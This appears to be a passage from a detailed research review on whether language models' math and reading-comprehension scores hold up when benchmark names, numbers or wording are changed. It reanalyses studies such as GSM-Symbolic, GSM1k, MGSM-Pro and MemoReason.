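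The correction reduces the risk of wrongly concluding that a particular model does worse on the variants. It does not test whether the models do worse as a group, but the scores suggest that they do. Nineteen of the 20 models, all except Mistral-7b-v0.3, were less accurate on the variants. Reporting that only 8 of the 20 gaps were significant therefore makes the pattern look less consistent than it was.

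### How much of the gap number size explains

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a number load of 5.1. The variant with 72 blocks, 58 animals, 91 rings and 350 toys has a load of 8.1. Making one of the numbers ten times larger adds 1 to the load.

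They then added this measure to the mixed model to see whether a gap remained between originals and variants with the same number load. For Phi-2, each extra unit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. By this estimate, the larger numbers in that toy variant would alone cut Phi-2's odds by more than half (0.76³ ≈ 0.44).

The table shows the eight models whose gaps were significant before the correction for multiple tests.

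| Model | Variant gap in the rerun (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number load | Still significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma2-9b | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Llama3-8b | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
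| Gemma-2b | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral-7b | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Controlling for number load made four of the eight gaps non-significant, so the researchers are right that it accounts for significance in half of the cases, but this doesn't mean that number size explains those four gaps. Only Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio moved a long way towards 1, and roughly half of its gap remained (on the logarithmic scale that the statistical model uses). About four fifths of the gap remained for Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. Their gaps had been only just significant, so a small reduction made them non-significant.

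Number load is also a crude measure. It ignores fractions, decimals, numbers written as words, and whether a calculation involves carrying or an awkward division. A better measure might explain more of the gap. On this evidence, larger numbers contributed substantially to the gaps of a few models and had no detectable effect on others.

### Changing the prompt

Długosz and colleagues next gave the eight models four other prompts. One reworded the worked examples, and another also listed the known quantities and the goal under separate headings. The last two asked for a short program, which a computer ran to do the calculation. Five of the eight models had no significant gap with any of these prompts.

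The results for Phi-2 are the clearest. The gap between its accuracy on the originals and on the variants persisted with both ordinary-language prompts. With the simpler of the two code prompts, however, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, up from 39.7% of the variants with the original prompt. Most of its errors evidently came from calculation, but not all. On one variant about a six-hour car hire in which the hourly price rises after the first paid hour, Phi-2 kept doubling the price for more than forty hours.

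The scores only partly support the idea that Gemma-2b struggled because it lost track of the quantities. Compared with the reworded prompt, listing the quantities raised accuracy on the variants from 10.9% to 14.5% but lowered it on the originals from 21.0% to 12.0%. The gap closed mostly because the model did worse on the originals, which would be unexpected if listing the quantities helped.

Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b had significant gaps only with the original prompt, and number load made little difference to them. The researchers attribute these gaps to patterns learned from the training data, but say they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting. Llama3-8b performed poorly with the new formats. Its accuracy on the variants fell from 47.4% to 16.6% with the reworded prompt, and it often returned an empty answer. The researchers compare this to people doing two tasks at once and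 failing at both.

These profiles are best treated as hypotheses. The researchers chose the eight models because their gaps were large in the first test, but some of those gaps were probably large by luck and would tend to shrink in a second test whatever the prompt. Results from the other 12 models could have helped estimate how much gaps would shrink or grow, but the researchers report gap estimates with the new prompts for only one of them, Gemma2-2b.

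Individual errors can also fit more than one profile. In a variant of the toy problem, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, so there are 90 bouncy balls. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, which is an arithmetic error. It then subtracted 238 from 158, which is a set-up error, and concluded that the problem contained a mistake.

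### A cross-check with newly written questions

GSM1k, a set of new problems from Zhang and colleagues, avoids some of these difficulties. The first drafts of these problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the problems in GSM8K, much as the variants in GSM-Symbolic do. Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until the distributions of answers in the two sets were as similar as possible. They matched only the final answers, so the numbers within the problems may still differ.

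Other checks suggest that the two sets are alike. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new question among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-2, which is older than GSM8K and so could not have trained on it, scored almost the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because it solved less than 1% of either.

The next table compares the gaps for models that appear in both lines of research, except the base models with doubtful published scores. A negative number means the model did better on the new questions.

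| Model | GSM-Symbolic, published | GSM-Symbolic, rerun | GSM1k, standard prompt | GSM1k, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 11.6 | 20.3 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 7.4 | 8.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3-medium | 6.5 | 2.8 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2b-it | 2.8 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
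| GPT-4o | 0.1 | not tested | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | −0.6 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

Without GPT-4o, the average gap is 6 to 7 points on GSM-Symbolic and 1 to 3 points on GSM1k. If memorised questions fully explained the two gaps, they should be about the same size. The larger gap on GSM-Symbolic is consistent with its variants also being harder. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and the GSM1k questions may be slightly easier than those in GSM8K, which would hide some memorisation.

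The results depend a good deal on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with two prompts, one with worked examples from GSM8K and the other with different examples and a different answer format. Their p-values appear to be one-sided, although the paper calls them two-tailed. By the stricter two-sided standard, 17 models did significantly worse on the new questions with the first prompt and 12 with the second, but only five did so with both. They stress that the same model families tend to show drops with both prompts. For a single model, though, a gap of a few points on one prompt is weak evidence of memorisation.

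Among the strongest models of the time, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones with both prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have kept the test out of the training data, or that the models may have learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. They lean towards the second explanation. With the standard prompt, Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone.

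GSM1k has not been kept up as a test of newer models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used it, has been marked as deprecated since January 2025. *GSM-SEM* (2026) provides some more recent evidence, using rewrites of GSM8K that change more than names and numbers. On its least strictly filtered set, accuracy fell by 2.8% for GPT-4.1 and by 1.1% for Grok 3, though the drop for Grok 3 was not significant.

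### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

The statistical criticism does not account for the drops on GSM-NoOp, the dataset that adds irrelevant statements to the questions. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on it than on the original questions. The remaining dispute is over whether the added statements were really irrelevant.

Researchers tested this in a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants. Of these, 945 were usable. The models' accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

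The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5.5, to judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It approved only 117 of the 945. One rejected clause said that a review had found three of a player's baskets to be worth two points instead of three, which could easily change his total. An approved clause mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more items when the customer was buying fewer. On the approved questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

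The researchers conclude that the models were mostly making a reasonable guess that the extra information mattered. The audit makes this plausible, although the two auditors often disagreed. GPT-5.5 approved 12% of the clauses and Opus 4.6 approved 36%, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection. But both auditors are language models, and they may have rejected the clauses that language models tend to misinterpret. No people checked the clauses or answered the questions. The stricter selection had only 117 questions, each worth almost a percentage point, so a small real loss could have gone unnoticed.

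Ambiguity doesn't explain every failure in the original study either. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Liam buys school supplies, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The question clearly concerns the current price, so the answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Another example is less clear, because a reader might reasonably wonder why it mentions a donation. It asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items.

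The rerun is evidence that clearly irrelevant clauses now lower newer models' scores on school arithmetic only slightly. It does not show whether swapping names and numbers still lowers their scores, because the researchers compared the same variants with and without the added clauses and did not compare the variants with the original questions.

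## Number and name changes in other languages, larger numbers and harder mathematics

### Nine languages and newer models

GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 or earlier, only in English. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, used the same approach with 18 models, most of them from 2025, in nine languages. They started from MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K questions with translations, and turned 248 of them into templates. The templates change a number only if it is written in digits, and the other two questions contain no digits. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The 16 and the 2 can change, but the three and the four stay the same because they are spelled out.

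A language model marked the names and numbers in the translated questions, and native speakers corrected its work. They fixed fewer than 10% of the templates in Chinese, French and Japanese, but about 70% in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They also supplied local names, such as Zainabu for Carla in Swahili. Each template has five variants with new names, five with new numbers and five with both. Three further sets have the same changes plus an irrelevant sentence.

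The models wrote out their steps, but the researchers switched off "thinking", the long reasoning that many newer models do before answering. Five models don't allow thinking to be switched off, so the researchers ran those at the lowest setting. The scores may therefore understate what the models can do with thinking on. The table gives the English results, in percent, for ten of the 18 models.

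| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Gap with new numbers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 | 97.3 | 95.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 | not reported | 92.8 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 92.7 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 | 95.0 | 83.1 | 13.7 |
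| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.2 | 93.4 | 68.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3 | 80.5 | 56.0 | 34.3 |

Changing the names lowered most models' scores by less than two points in English. Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, lost almost ten points in English but only 2.3 on average across the nine languages, and no other model's average changed by more than 1.6. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, though newer models lost much less than older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.7 points, and its successor lost 3.5.

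The older models' losses are suspiciously large. Gemma 2 27B lost 3.7 points on GSM-Symbolic and 34.3 on MGSM-Pro, although both tests use GSM8K questions. The new numbers in MGSM-Pro are probably much harder to calculate with, but Xu and colleagues don't report the ranges they allowed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also included eight worked examples in their prompts, while Xu and colleagues normally included none. This difference seems to matter less, since the average gap for GPT-OSS 20B only narrowed from 6.9 points to 5.4 with eight examples.

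An analysis of individual mistakes also points to arithmetic as a cause of the lower scores. The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify two models' errors on number-swapped questions, and human checkers agreed with its labels at least 90% of the time. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors on 14.8% of these questions and DeepSeek V3 on 4.0%. Gemini got only 3.2% of the original questions wrong for any reason, so its arithmetic errors must have risen by at least 11.6 percentage points, which accounts for most of its drop in accuracy.

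Faulty variants could account for part of the remaining losses. Six models from four developers all scored between 92.7% and 95.3% on the English number swaps, as they would if a few questions were unanswerable or wrongly marked. But such questions can hardly exceed 4.7% of the total, because Gemini 3 Flash got the rest right. They could in principle explain the whole loss for GPT-5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, but no more than about a third of the loss for GPT-4.1. The original French questions have a similar ceiling, with ten models from five developers all scoring between 88.7% and 91.5%.

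### Losses in languages with little training text

Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less robust in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The next table shows the average results for the ten models in their main comparison.

| Language | Originals (%) | Loss with new numbers (points) | Loss with new numbers and an irrelevant sentence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
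| English | 96.4 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Chinese | 91.0 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| French | 90.3 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| Japanese | 88.4 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| Amharic | 72.0 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Igbo | 71.7 | 10.3 | 14.6 |
| Yoruba | 68.3 | 8.1 | 12.1 |
| Twi | 43.9 | 7.7 | 12.1 |

Changing only the numbers lowers accuracy by about as many percentage points in Twi as in English, and Igbo is the only exception. The gap between languages widens mainly when the question also includes an added irrelevant sentence, which gives the model more text to misread. The difference between Twi and English is larger as a share of the questions the models could originally solve, with losses of about 18% in Twi and 7% in English. Both measures are defensible, but a model that solves only 44% of the questions has fewer points to lose.

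The error analysis suggests that poor comprehension and poor calculation are largely separate problems. For DeepSeek V3, the share of questions with a language error rose from 1.2% in English to 62.0% in Twi, while arithmetic errors stayed between 2.4% and 6.0% in every language. Asking the models to reason in the language of the question instead of English barely changed the average gap, which went from 12.7 to 13.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and stayed at 6.3 for DeepSeek V3.

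This separation also explains the most striking change in the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash came third on the original questions, averaged over all languages. It dropped to seventh when the researchers changed names and numbers and added an irrelevant sentence, and would have ranked eighth with new numbers alone. Even on the altered questions, it came third in the African languages, where comprehension matters most, but it fell to twelfth in English, Chinese, French and Japanese. GPT-OSS 120B did the opposite, ranking third in those four languages and ninth in the African ones. Smaller moves in the rankings mean little, because only 1.1 points separated fifth place from eighth on the altered questions.

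### Larger numbers

Two studies from 2025 varied the size of the numbers. Shrestha and colleagues, whose finding about set-up errors came up earlier, used six levels of increasing size. This table shows the percentage of answers that had a sound plan but contained a mistake in calculating or copying.

| Model | Originals | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
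| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 38.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 12 | 9.3 | 25.1 | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 1.9 | 25.1 | 59.1 | 68.8 |

At the mildest level, the models made about as many calculation and copying mistakes as on the original problems. At higher levels, the models differed widely. Llama 3.2 3B made such mistakes in more than two thirds of its answers at the highest level, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, made almost none at any level. Changing the numbers can therefore turn a problem into a hard arithmetic test for some models but not for others.

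In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) generated 2,000 variants of each of 250 GSM8K questions, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999. In one question, Fabian buys 5 kg of apples at $2 a kilogram and 3 packs of sugar, each $1 cheaper than a kilogram of apples, and pays $13. A variant in the 1-to-99 set could have 87 kg of apples at $64 a kilogram and 45 packs of sugar, each $19 cheaper than a kilogram of apples, for a total of $7,593. The steps are identical, but the arithmetic is harder to do without a calculator.

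The six models averaged 87% on the originals, 68% on the easier variants and 36% on the harder ones. To find out why scores fell, the researchers had another model replace the numbers in each wrong solution with letters. If the formula matched the template's, the set-up was right and the mistake was in the calculation. Calculation errors rose from 3.3% of all answers on the originals to 17.9% on the easier variants and 44.8% on the harder ones. Set-up errors rose from 9.9% to 14.1% and 19.2%. Calculation errors made up roughly four fifths of the additional mistakes.

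The rise in set-up errors is the more interesting result, if it holds up, because larger numbers shouldn't change the plan for solving a problem. Some of the rise may come from the method, because replacing the numbers with letters worked only about 90% of the time in a trial. When it failed on a sound solution, the procedure would usually have recorded a set-up error. If one in ten calculation errors were misclassified this way, that would account for about half of the rise on the harder variants. Shrestha and colleagues also found more set-up errors with larger numbers, using a different procedure, so the effect is probably real but smaller than these figures suggest.

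The scores on the original questions may also be inflated, because Yang and colleagues took those questions from GSM8K's training set, which developers are free to train on. Some of the drop in accuracy on the easier variants could then reflect memorisation of the originals, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish this from the effect of harder arithmetic.

### Repeating the old answer

A more direct check for memorisation is to count how often a model gives the original answer after the numbers change. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this with three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They first had the models answer MGSM questions in 11 languages without any working, and kept the questions that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts,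 since a correct answer without working may come from memory. They then changed one number in each question, intending to change the answer.

In English, the models gave the old answer to 27–32% of these questions when they showed no working, and to 16–25% when they did. The rates without working were higher in some other languages, reaching 43–51% in Japanese.

Even these rates overstate recall. According to a check with Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 10% of the edits left the right answer unchanged, so the old answer was still correct. The rates also appear to count a question if any of ten attempts produced the old answer. The researchers had also picked the questions where memorisation was most likely. Some recall probably occurred, but when models could show their working, it affected a small minority of even these questions.

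Liu and colleagues also paraphrased the same questions without changing the numbers. The models solved 99% to 100% of the English paraphrases when they wrote out their working and 70% to 86% when they didn't, although they had solved all the original questions without working. This suggests that success without working depended somewhat on the exact wording, or on luck in the first round of attempts.

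### The same quantity in another form

The same quantity can be written in different forms, such as 0.75 litres and 3/4 of a litre. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 3,600 simple problems and restated them with fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units. The test covered five open systems, two of them versions of the same model, with thinking off or low.

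On problems with scientific notation, the models at first scored only 0.5% to 34.7%. This was mostly because the program that read their answers accepted 1.494e4 but not the more usual 1.494 × 10⁴, and the prompt had not specified which form to use. Once the program accepted both, the scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of the larger Qwen model's remaining failures were answers cut off by the length limit.

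Some real errors remained. Fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points for the Qwen systems and by about 9 for Mistral Small 4, but had no clear effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Mistral also made errors with units. Asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it multiplied correctly but answered "3630 meters" instead of 36.3. Its accuracy on problems with smaller units was 69.9%, and 265 of its 301 wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. Most of these errors came from two of the four templates that used units, so 69.9% is not a general measure of how well the model converts units.

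A fault like the one in the answer reader could affect any test that makes numbers larger, because models are more likely to write large answers with separators or powers of ten. Xu and colleagues do not explain how their software extracted answers. Given their error analysis, such a fault is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps in MGSM-Pro, but the analysis covered only two models.

### New wording with the numbers fixed

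*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) changes the names and story in math problems but keeps every number. It uses 130 fairly hard school competition problems, half of them from the MATH dataset. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each problem four times, changing the people, the setting and the letters used for unknowns in ways that were supposed to leave the right answer the same. Human reviewers then checked the new versions.

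GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the rewordings, a difference of one problem out of 130. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored very slightly higher on the rewordings, while the two Claude models lost 3.3 points each. Of the 34 models, six improved, and the largest loss was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

One example from Kirtane and colleagues, who describe sensitivity to wording as a fundamental challenge, suggests that some of their rewordings changed the mathematics. In the original problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and each is paid per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x more dogs or x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, so (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x) and x = 5. In the rewording, Alice owns 16 first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same whether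 she acquired 4y more first editions or he gave her y of his signed copies. The gift adds no first editions, so the second ratio is 16/(12 − y) and the answer is 8, but the answer key still lists 5.

This example may have shaped the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose their style of rewording after a trial on a single problem, apparently this one. OpenAI's o1-mini solved the original in all five attempts and got no credit for the fully reworded version. If it answered 8, it had read the question correctly. It is unknown how many of the 520 rewordings have similar flaws, but a few would be enough to lower scores by one or two points.

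The same team also ran GSM-Symbolic on 21 open models, most of them newer than those in the original study. On average, the models scored about 2.4 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the GSM8K test questions. The two scores cover different sets of problems, since only 100 of the test questions have templates.

### Engineering problems and university mathematics

Outside school mathematics, tests tend to change several things at once. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on original and rewritten versions of engineering problems, many of them from public benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.5% on problems that need a single formula, and from 66.6% to 61.6% on problems with several steps. The multi-step losses ranged from 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

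These figures don't isolate the effect of new numbers, because the language model that rewrote the problems could change the wording, the numbers or both. It was also instructed to make the answer "as difficult as possible", so a loss of 1.4 points on the simpler problems is surprisingly small.

A third version of each problem removed the engineering context, leaving only the mathematics, and supplied any constants the solver would otherwise have had to know. Average accuracy on the multi-step problems was 79.2%, 12.6 points higher than on the originals. Adding formulas and constants to the full text raised accuracy only to 68.6%, so most of the benefit probably came from not having to turn a description into equations. That step was a bigger obstacle for these models than the rewriting.

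Problems with no story avoid this difficulty. The Ramanujan Machine, a mathematics research project, describes a benchmark called ASyMOB with 17,092 problems in university subjects such as integration and differential equations. They include variations on a set of starting problems, made through small numerical or symbolic changes. Some changes insert an expression that equals 1, which leaves the answer unchanged but gives the solver more to simplify. Some kinds of change lowered success rates by up to 70%, but the rates fell much less for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most advanced models tested.

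Some weaker models improved by more than 30% on the changed problems when they could run computer code, while the strongest gained little. This fits the results from school arithmetic, where most of the extra errors were in calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the most robust models on ASyMOB but lost 13.7 points on the English questions in MGSM-Pro. This may be partly because it was tested without thinking in MGSM-Pro, though the two tests also require different skills.

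### Competition problems and unpublished problems

Competition mathematics is a harder test, but it supplies few problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) builds templates from the AMC and the AIME, two American school competitions. It could convert 37 of 40 AMC questions from 2023, 24 of 30 AIME questions from 2024 and 25 of 30 from 2025, and it has about five variants of each. Each AIME template therefore counts for about four percentage points of a year's score. Averaging over five variants makes a score steadier from run to run but doesn't add new kinds of problem.

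With so many variants per question, the scoring rule can affect the score more than the new numbers do. If a model gets credit for a template only when it solves every variant, as in the functional version of MATH, ordinary mistakes lower the score. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of five variants would score 33%. A fair comparison would also ask the original question five times and require five correct answers. Only a drop below that score could be due to the changes.

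Unpublished problems are a simpler test for memorisation, because a model cannot recall answers it has never seen. Success on them would also be evidence that models do more than imitate solutions to very similar problems, provided the new problems really differ from published ones. The same model's accuracy could still depend on the names or values used, and researchers would have to repeat the problems with different ones to rule that out.

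## Renamed people, places and dates in documents and stories

Names in a document about real events may be linked to facts a model learned in training, whereas names in school word problems are usually arbitrary. If the model is asked when Charles de Gaulle founded France's Fifth Republic, its answer may come from the document, its training, or both. Researchers change the names and dates in such documents to find out how much a model's performance depends on facts it learned in training.

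### One false fact in a true passage

A knowledge conflict occurs when a text contradicts what a model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by changing one fact in a passage. In their example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked who the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

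The researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. After they replaced the answer in the passage, Google's T5 model rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It repeated the old answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. The models repeated old answers most often on questions they had been trained on, and larger versions of T5 repeated them more often than smaller ones.

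Many of the remaining answers matched neither version of the passage, and clumsy edits may have caused some of these. When the researchers checked a sample, they judged 84% of the edited passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) also notes that swapping names can lower scores by damaging a passage's grammar.

A model is sometimes right to ignore the passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze point out in *Task Matters* that earlier studies assumed a model should always rely on the text it is given. But if a passage says the US fought Taiwan, a model asked to check it for errors should notice that this is false.

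### The Linda problem

A well-known puzzle can be as familiar to a model as a well-known fact. In the Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and concerned about social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

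In an informal exchange reported in *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023), ChatGPT was not misled by the Linda problem even though Linda had been renamed Marta and her age changed to 33. In *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), Jiang, Xie and colleagues looked for subtler effects by putting the Linda problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example, followed by a new problem of the same kind. In one case, GPT-4 solved the new problem when the example was about Linda but got it wrong when the example was about Bob.

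To test whether such changes mattered in general, they counted the pairs in which a model solved only the original version and those in which it solved only the changed one. If the wording makes no difference, random mistakes should make the two counts about equal. With counts of 40 and 20, the test statistic is (40 − 20)/√(40 + 20) = 2.6, which is unlikely to arise by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected a model that reasons to be perfectly consistent. This test is fairer because it allows for ordinary mistakes.

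The same researchers tested a classic puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses by racing at most five at a time. The usual answer is seven races. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the horses became other animals, and also when the numbers changed. However, the printed version of the puzzle asks for the fastest three at the start and the top five at the end. A model that recognises the puzzle can still answer seven despite this inconsistency. Replacing the horses with bunnies may make the puzzle harder to recognise, so the faulty wording could account for part of the drop.

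Jiang and colleagues conclude that models' success on classic problems depends largely on recognising superficial patterns. Their test can show that a change of wording matters, but a statistically significant result doesn't mean that the effect is large or that the model can't reason without the familiar words.

### Documents about invented countries

To test whether familiar names help a model reason, researchers need a document in which nothing is familiar and nothing contradicts what the model learned in training. A document with one false fact instead tests whether the model relies on the document or on its training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 short texts on well-known subjects such as companies, space missions and natural disasters, most of them introductions to Wikipedia articles. The researchers turned each text into a template and filled it in ten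 times with invented names and new numbers and dates.

One example is about a country called Velanthor. The original is recognisably the history of France, and the real values in this table come from French history.

| What the template replaces | Real value | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Year of liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| Government set up after liberation | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
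| War during which it collapsed | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Its successor | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
| Year the successor was formed | 1958 | 1949 |
| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |
| Years from liberation to the successor | 14 | 11 |

The last row is the answer to one of the questions, and a program recalculates it from the new dates. To keep the text coherent, events must stay in the same order, new numbers must be fairly close to the old ones, and figures that add up to a total must still do so. Claude Opus 4.6 invented the names and drafted the templates and questions. The researchers checked that the names did not already exist, and 15 people reviewed the templates and questions. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction.

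Each document has 12 questions. Some ask for a fact stated in the text, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or some other inference. A third of the answers change with the names and numbers, and a third stay the same. The remaining questions ask for information that is not in the document, so the model should decline to answer. The prompt instructed models to use only the document.

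The table shows the results for all nine models. The two columns of changes cover only the questions that require reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, real documents (%) | Accuracy, invented documents (%) | Change where the answer changes (points) | Change where the answer stays the same (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −7.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −8.0 | +0.4 |
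| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −7.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −6.5 | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −8.1 | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | −6.6 | +1.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −7.8 | −6.0 |

All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed. These questions make up a quarter of the test but account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall decline. Its error rate on them rose from about 3% to 11%. Where the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 35B and OLMo 3 Instruct), and two did slightly better.

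The largest losses were mostly on questions that involve neither arithmetic nor dates, where scores fell by 7.4 to 15.7 points, so harder arithmetic is not the main cause. When models only had to find a fact in the text and that fact had changed, both GPT-OSS models and OLMo 3 Think lost 7 to 9 points, about as much as on the reasoning questions. These models may have had some trouble just reading or copying unfamiliar names.

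### Half-invented documents and longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names, numbers and dates. Accuracy was lowest when they had replaced between 50% and 80%, and in six of the seven models tested it then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.88% at 80% replacement and 92.30% at full replacement. This suggests that unfamiliarity is not the only problem, since it alone should make accuracy fall steadily as the share of invented details rises.

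The likely reason is that a half-invented document creates knowledge conflicts. For example, a claim that Charles de Gaulle formed the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949 contradicts the model's existing knowledge of him. A fully invented document avoids this conflict because it doesn't mention him. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a conflict can carry over into later reasoning steps when a new fact fails to replace the old one. But the recovery was less than one point in every model and may be partly chance, so knowledge conflicts seem to cause only a small part of the loss.

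More reasoning did not close the gap between real and invented documents. Raising GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 90.75% to 94.25% on real documents and from 87.65% to 89.90% on invented ones. The gap grew from 3.1 to 4.35 points, but this increase was not significant. High effort lowered both scores and left the gap unchanged. Extra reasoning can help a model combine facts correctly in either version, but it would do less to correct a misread name and nothing to correct a faulty question. With real documents, it may also give the model more opportunity to check its work against what it remembers.

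### How often models repeat the real-world fact

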